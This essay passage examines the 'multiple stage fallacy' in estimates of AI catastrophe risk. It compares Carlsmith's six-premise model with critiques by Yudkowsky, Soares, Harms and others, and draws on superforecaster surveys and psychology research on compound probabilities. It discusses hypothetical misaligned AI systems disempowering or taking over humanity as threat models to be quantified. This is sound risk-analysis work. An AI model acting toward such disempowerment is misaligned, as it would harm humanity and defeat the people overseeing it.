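Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people treat optional stages as required and fail to condition properly. But he complains that others have latched onto the name and stopped looking for the actual mistake, though having many stages does not in itself make an estimate wrong.

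Byrnes also gives an example of proper conditioning. Suppose an AI company notices and fixes three problems, one after another, each only after it has appeared. Byrnes thinks this should make people *less* confident that the company will prevent a fourth problem before it happens, because the company has shown that it reacts to problems rather than anticipating them. A company with a record of preventing small problems in advance would deserve more confidence.

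The longest early reply came from Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whose work Yudkowsky had called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chances that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) points out that his probabilities were already conditional, as he had explained in a footnote to the original post. He had also tried to imagine the later stages properly. For instance, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that could scan it would probably have very cheap computing.

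Kaufman accepts that it is really hard to absorb a string of imagined surprises, and counts this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admits that his first version had so many categories for "other" failures that together they gave the project a 75 percent chance of failing, which he fixed in a later version. But he rejects the criticism that he left out alternative routes, because the ones people had suggested to him seemed far less likely than the main one. For example, he put physical revival without scanning below 0.1 percent. He also rejects the suggestion of motivated skepticism. He had wanted cryonics to work, set a threshold before building the model, and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it.

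The person who reposted Yudkowsky's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum was not fully convinced by this. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. Success would therefore be surprising, and one simple explanation for it would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make researchers more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to look for explanations like this across some thirty probabilities and adjust each one, which seems close to impossible. This is a good argument for using fewer stages, or at least for rechecking the later estimates after setting the early ones, but it doesn't show that Kaufman's final answer was badly wrong.

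Kaufman also thinks the method is useful in general, because it makes people think through the steps and protects them from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or how much can go wrong. His evidence is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will go from first contact to a purchase. They estimate the rate at each step and multiply the rates together. He says the results are imperfect but much better than guessing the overall rate.

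That is a success for multiplication, but it transfers poorly to AI risk. A business can count how many people who reached the third step went on to the fourth, so it can calculate conditional probabilities from data, whereas Carlsmith had to estimate his by imagining that the earlier stages had happened. Kaufman thought two examples were too few to judge the method and asked readers for more, both successes and failures.

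Carlsmith knew about this exchange and cited both men in 2021. His report gives three cautions close to Yudkowsky's objection: people may treat premises as less connected than they are, they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. He answers that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. Some outcomes do require many steps, and a bias in one method does not show that another is better.

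It is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's advice to give up the method, because someone who says "30 percent" without listing any stages has still made an unstated assumption about whether people would correct an early failure. But knowing about a bias does not remove it, and Carlsmith says that these biases may remain in his numbers.

### Yudkowsky's attack on the 80 percent

In August 2025, Yudkowsky applied the objection directly to Carlsmith's report in a comment on a LessWrong discussion about "moderates" and "radicals" on AI risk. He asked how moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that now looked absurd, and gave Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate as an example. He described it as a multiple-stage fallacy with only an 80 percent chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI.

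Another commenter replied that this was false as stated, because Carlsmith's 80 percent was for *strong incentives* to build APS systems, which are defined much more specifically than "agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter still agreed with him that the report suffers from the fallacy, and had thought at the time that it was wrong in an important way. The commenter argued that AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems, so the premise is not strictly required.

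The commenter put the incentives premise at about 90 percent, perhaps 95, because some other kind of AI that narrowly misses the definition of APS might be more competitive by the time APS systems become feasible. Another participant thought even 90 percent was far too low and offered to bet, suggesting that spending over $1 billion a year toward such systems should count as a strong incentive. The commenter had a much larger sum in mind. Carlsmith's report gives little help here because it never specifies how strong an incentive has to be.

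The 80 percent figure for strong incentives got a lot of attention, but it has only a small effect on the total. Raising it to 90 percent and leaving the other premises alone gives 5.8 percent, and raising it to 100 percent gives 6.4 percent. If Carlsmith's 5 percent was badly wrong, most of the error must be somewhere else.

The participants also argued about whether the mistake should have been obvious in 2021. Yudkowsky blamed it on a preference for moderate-sounding conclusions. One person answered that these questions had been confusing at the time, and that calling the answer obvious afterwards adds no evidence. Another compared the report to a published proof with a flaw that mathematicians find only after someone produces a counterexample. That comparison fits a claim that events have refuted, but Carlsmith's estimate concerns a catastrophe by 2070, and events since 2021 are much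 clearer evidence against his numbers for the early premises than against the product of all the stages.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

A more detailed argument followed the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent. He reached that estimate by listing five ways humanity could escape this outcome.

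| Way to escape | Chance that it works, if the earlier ones fail | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces adequate alignment | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% |
| A frightening near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

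The numbers in the last column multiply to 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog knew about Yudkowsky's objection but denied that it applied, because he had explicitly assumed at each step that the earlier escapes had failed. He thought Silver's case was different, since a Trump who had survived several stages was very likely to survive the rest. He also pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply.

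Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long rebuttal. He agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but thinks the review makes all three mistakes Yudkowsky describes. He argues that calling a number conditional does not make it conditional. His best evidence is one of the reasons Bentham's Bulldog gives for the third row, that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning. That row applies only if ordinary training, which already includes reinforcement learning, has failed, so the review counts the same reason for optimism twice.

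Any reader can check this specific error, and it could matter a good deal. If accounting for the earlier failure reduced the chance that better methods succeed from 70 percent to 40 percent, the total would double to 5.2 percent. Harms later added that he may have read the second row too narrowly, and that Bentham's Bulldog probably meant current alignment methods in general. That reading would weaken some of Harms's other criticisms but increase the overlap with the third row.

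Harms also objects to the review's use of an "outside view" at each step, meaning a general presumption of uncertainty instead of a judgment about the particular situation. He imagines someone dividing the next century into a hundred years and giving each a reasonable-sounding 99 percent chance of survival. The chance of surviving all hundred is only 37 percent, which implies a 63 percent chance of doom. The example supports his point, but it also shows that the bias can either raise or lower the estimated risk. It lowers the probability of whichever outcome someone has written as a list of things that must all happen, which here is survival.

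Bentham's Bulldog comes close to making this mistake in a footnote. He suggests that someone who finds the details too hard could just assign 50 percent to each of the five steps and get about 3 percent. But that result depends on the number of steps. The same method gives 12.5 percent with three steps and 50 percent with one.

Harms's own argument has some of the same problem. To dispute the 60 percent estimate for a shutdown after a near miss, he lists five steps that must all happen. The AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Using his opponent's method, he multiplies five steps at 80 percent each to get about one in three. But people frightened and organized enough to defeat a dangerous AI would probably be quite likely to ban it afterwards. By the standard Harms applies to the review, one in three is therefore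 too low, unless the 80 percent figures already account for this connection.

He proposes to fix this by using two stages. The first is whether anybody builds superintelligence, which a warning might prevent. The second is whether it turns out fine if somebody does, because alignment is easy, or hard but achievable, or because the AI never outcompetes people. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply about a 93 percent chance of the second. That is the same claim as the separate estimates of 70, 70 and 20 percent, but it sounds much bolder, and seeing it stated outright might well lead Bentham's Bulldog to lower it. But someone who starts with two stages still has to weigh all three possibilities before giving a number, and readers will find it harder to tell which of them that person got wrong.

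## Does splitting the risk into stages make the estimate too low?

Even if Carlsmith had conditioned each of his six probabilities perfectly, their product would leave some catastrophes out. It covers only futures in which every premise is true, while the full risk has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises true) + P(catastrophe, but at least one premise false)

That is why Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound. He mentions systems built out of curiosity, systems too limited to count as APS, and misaligned systems that nobody found attractive to deploy but that a developer releases by accident. Soares gave most weight to accidental release.

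Carlsmith's allowance of one or two percentage points implies that such cases make up between a sixth and a little over a quarter of his total. A share of half would put the total at about 10 percent, but he told Soares that he doubted the share was anywhere near that high. He argued that nearly any story of AI catastrophe involves a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity, so the premises about incentives and alignment difficulty can fail most easily. Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, describes a case in which the premise about alignment difficulty fails. Aligning a system might take only a little extra computing power, but the companies that do this might gradually lose out to those that don't.

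Counting cases like these could plausibly double Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate. But their omission doesn't explain why his estimate is so far below Soares's 77 percent, because Soares also multiplies the probabilities of his premises and leaves out the same sort of case.

### Survival as a list of things that must go right

Soares also worried that the number of stages had produced Carlsmith's 5 percent. Six stages at 50 percent each multiply to 1.6 percent, three multiply to 12.5 percent, and the geometric mean of those two products is close to 5 percent. The coincidence is weak evidence, since Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises range from 40 to 95 percent and many other sets of numbers multiply to about 5 percent.

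Carlsmith's appendix also restates the argument in terms of ways to avoid catastrophe: APS systems won't be feasible, or alignment won't be much harder, or misaligned systems won't disempower people. Framed this way, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 95 percent. Soares replied that this doesn't answer his objection, because any one of these conditions is enough for survival. Six such conditions at 50 percent each would give a 98 percent chance of survival. He wanted a list of things that must *all* go right instead. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that approaches alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent, which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

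Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that the result depends on whether people need all three to survive. They might survive with less than twenty years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If survival has a 30 percent chance when at least one of the three is missing, the overall chance of survival is about 46 percent, roughly double Soares's illustrative figure. Soares's list gives a lower bound on survival for the same reason that Carlsmith's gives a lower bound on catastrophe.

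More generally, Carlsmith answers that some claims do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thinks a good breakdown has about as many steps as the claim has parts, and includes as a premise any hidden factor that links the steps. For Trump's nomination, that premise might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, he suggested very rapid progress, a generally incompetent response by civilization, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff in general". This standard is sensible, but his own six premises don't meet it because they include none of those factors.

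Lifland compares the problem to a strategy board game, in which players aim for positions they can win from. He thinks going premise by premise leads people to picture one system and forget how many developers could deploy one. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent, compared with 10 percent if all ten would succeed or fail together.

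Larsen agrees that good outcomes need many things to go right, since the future could still be bad if one of Carlsmith's premises fails. He would use a tree with more requirements for both good and bad outcomes. But some of his examples, such as a dictatorship that uses aligned AI or a permanent commitment to bad values, are outside the scope of Carlsmith's question. A good future may need a dozen things to go right even if avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI needs only one or two.

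Listing routes to disaster can also inflate a risk estimate. Suppose a catastrophe could happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a true probability of 1 percent. Someone reluctant to go below 3 percent for any of them will get a total of 30 percent instead of 10. People rarely do this sum explicitly, and more often say that the case for catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning that any of several routes would be enough, and let the listener assume that the total is large.

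In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne examine how humanity could survive. They begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either is false, which could happen in four ways. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming that powerful, or people could ban the research. Powerful systems could have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do.

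This helps show what an optimist has to believe, but it doesn't give Soares what he asked for. Any one of the four stories is enough for survival, so the chance of doom is still a product, now of the probabilities that each story fails. If each story has a 50 percent chance of succeeding when the earlier ones fail, the chance of doom is about 6 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, it is about 41 percent.

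### Multiplied totals and direct estimates

If multiplying stages lowers an estimate, people should get higher totals when they use fewer stages or none. Carlsmith's three-premise version uses 65 percent for timelines, 35 percent for alignment difficulty and 20 percent for a resulting catastrophe. The total is 4.6 percent, close to his original 5.1 percent, but he had tried to make the versions consistent and admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The shorter version should have given a slightly higher total, because it no longer requires strong incentives. It probably came out lower because of rounding.

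Soares tried the same comparison on himself. His three-premise estimate was 77 percent, and when he assigned numbers to all six premises he got 69. He had predicted a drop, and took it as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy. About half of the drop comes from the premise about alignment difficulty. He treated strong incentives as certain, so this premise should have had the same probability in both versions, but he gave it 95 percent the first time and 90 the second. The rest of the drop comes from replacing one premise at 95 percent with two premises at 95 percent each. These were off-the-cuff numbers, rounded to the nearest 5 percent, from someone who expected the result.

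Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44 percent, but he gave a total of 65 percent. Reviewers didn't have to calculate their totals from their premises, and he had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern. He may have raised his total because he already believed the product was too low, or because he was counting routes to catastrophe outside the six premises, so the gap isn't independent evidence that multiplying stages biases estimates downward. The other eight reviewers who gave probabilities for all six premises stated totals within about a percentage point of their products.

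Good Judgment described the fallacy to its superforecasters in a survey and asked whether their multiplied estimate differed significantly from the one they would have given without multiplying, and in which direction. For 17 of the 21, the first-round numbers allow a comparison between the total they gave and the product of their stage probabilities. Thirteen of the totals match the product, apart from small differences that look like rounding. Those thirteen forecasters had probably just multiplied, so their totals are little evidence of what they would have estimated directly.

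Three of the other four gave totals above the products of their stage probabilities: 5 percent compared with 2.8, 15 compared with 0.4, and 5 compared with 0.007. The fourth gave a lower total, 12 percent compared with 16. Yudkowsky would expect totals to exceed products, but the largest gap looks like the result of a different mistake. The forecaster whose product was 0.007 percent gave 7, 5 and 6 percent for the last three premises, close to their total of 5 percent, roughly as if they were forecasting each outcome from today instead of assuming the earlier premises were true. Failing to condition at all can lower a product far more than conditioning a little too weakly.

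The product of the superforecasters' median stage probabilities doesn't have to equal their median estimate of the total risk, because different people can supply the middle answer to each question. Their final stage medians multiply to 0.2 percent, while their median total is 1 percent, which looks like the same bias. But in the first round the gap went the other way, with a product of 0.9 percent and a median total of 0.3 percent.

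*Multiple stages of fallacy* looks for correlations between the reviewers' answers at different stages. Reviewers who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think disempowerment likely, perhaps because they expected sudden jumps in capability. Those who expected strong incentives tended to expect high-impact failures, perhaps because they thought society handles strong incentives badly. The author used only about a dozen reviewers, had to fit Soares's three answers into six stages, and says readers should put almost no trust in the statistics. Correlations across reviewers also don't show that any one reviewer failed to condition each stage's probability properly on the earlier stages.

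Even so, such connections can matter a lot to someone who is unsure whom to believe. Nine of the original reviewers gave a number for every premise. Averaging their answers to each premise and multiplying the averages gives 5.6 percent, while multiplying each reviewer's own numbers and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2 percent. Someone who thought each of the nine equally likely to be right should use the second figure, because if the early premises come true, the reviewers who expected them to were more likely right about the rest. Lifland and Kokotajlo contribute almost three-quarters of that 11.2 percent, so it depends heavily on who happened to review the report. The gap between the two figures roughly measures how much lower a person's estimate can be if they compromise between different views one premise at a time, and Carlsmith may have done some of that.

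### How people judge compound events

Psychologists' findings on how people misjudge combined events don't all support Yudkowsky. In a 1973 paper, *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets on drawing marbles from bags. One bet won if a single draw from a half-red bag was red, a 50 percent chance. Another won if all seven draws from a 90 percent red bag were red, a 48 percent chance. Most people preferred the second. But they preferred the 50 percent bet to one that won if at least one of seven draws from a 10 percent red bag was red, a 52 percent chance.

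Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people start from the chance of a single step and adjust too little for the number of steps. People therefore overestimate the chance that every step will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. Tversky and Kahneman thought this would make people too confident in plans with many steps, and not worried enough about complex systems, such as nuclear reactors, that fail if any one of several parts does.

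If an outcome really needs six steps, this is a reason to multiply instead of trusting a direct estimate. But Bar-Hillel's participants knew the chance of each draw, and the draws were independent, whereas Carlsmith had to guess his probabilities and judge how each depended on the others. Direct estimates can be too high for the reason Bar-Hillel found, and products can be too low for the reason Yudkowsky gives. If Lifland is right that any one of many developers could cause a disaster on its own, the same research suggests that people's direct estimates will be too low.

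People also tend to underestimate the possibilities left off a list. For *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each would be responsible. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8 percent to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram with several major causes removed. They should have added the probability of those causes to "all other problems", raising it to about 47 percent, but they assigned it only 14 percent. Professional mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing. Readers of Carlsmith's six premises may likewise give too little weight to the routes he left out, even though he tells them the total is a lower bound.

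Breaking a category into examples tends to make it seem more likely. In *Support theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students gave a 58 percent chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 percent. So listing many ways AI could kill everyone should raise people's estimates of the risk, and listing many ways to survive should lower them. This applies more to Bentham's Bulldog's five escapes, or the four survival stories, than to Carlsmith's premises, which are steps in one story rather than alternatives.

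### What the passage of time can test

Time has begun to settle the first two premises. If APS systems are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong, only the last four of Carlsmith's 2021 numbers remain:

40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%

As of December 2026, the incentives premise looks close to settled. Companies sell AI agents that make and carry out plans, and are spending enormous sums on building better ones. The timelines premise is also largely met, though it is more open to dispute. The leading models produce original results in mathematics and computer security, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These abilities cover much of what Carlsmith meant by advanced capability and agentic planning. Strategic awareness is harder to judge, because a system can describe how power would help it without using that knowledge to choose its actions.

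Carlsmith gave the two premises together a 52 percent chance of coming true by 2070. They seem to have come true, but that alone is little evidence that his number was too low. Their coming true so early is stronger evidence. If today's systems qualify as APS systems, that favors Kokotajlo's 50 percent chance of such systems by 2030 over Carlsmith's 20 percent, by 2.5 to 1.

But putting 100 percent on the first two premises and leaving the others unchanged would be a mistake. The nine reviewers' probabilities for the last four premises together average 20 percent. Weighting each reviewer by the probability they gave the first two premises raises that average to 28 percent. The pessimists' weight increases only modestly because some optimists also expected capable AI. Anonymous 1 gave the timelines premise 90 percent, and Thorstad gave it 75 percent.

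The early arrival of these systems also affects the difficulty of alignment, because Carlsmith drew some hope from having fifty years to make progress, and researchers have had far less. Soares said he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070. But Carlsmith also expected researchers to learn a lot from working with advanced systems, and they can now do some of that work. Still, the first systems to meet his undemanding definition of APS may be too weak to threaten anyone, and their good behavior would be only limited evidence about how stronger ones would behave.

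These considerations can easily outweigh the change from 5.1 to 9.9 percent. If someone now assigns alignment difficulty 60 percent instead of 40, the total becomes 14.8 percent. If experience with real systems has persuaded them to lower it to 20, the total is 4.9 percent, slightly below Carlsmith's original estimate. The disempowerment premise may also need revising. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said he was considering changing his 40 percent for that premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of AI damage and those with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed.
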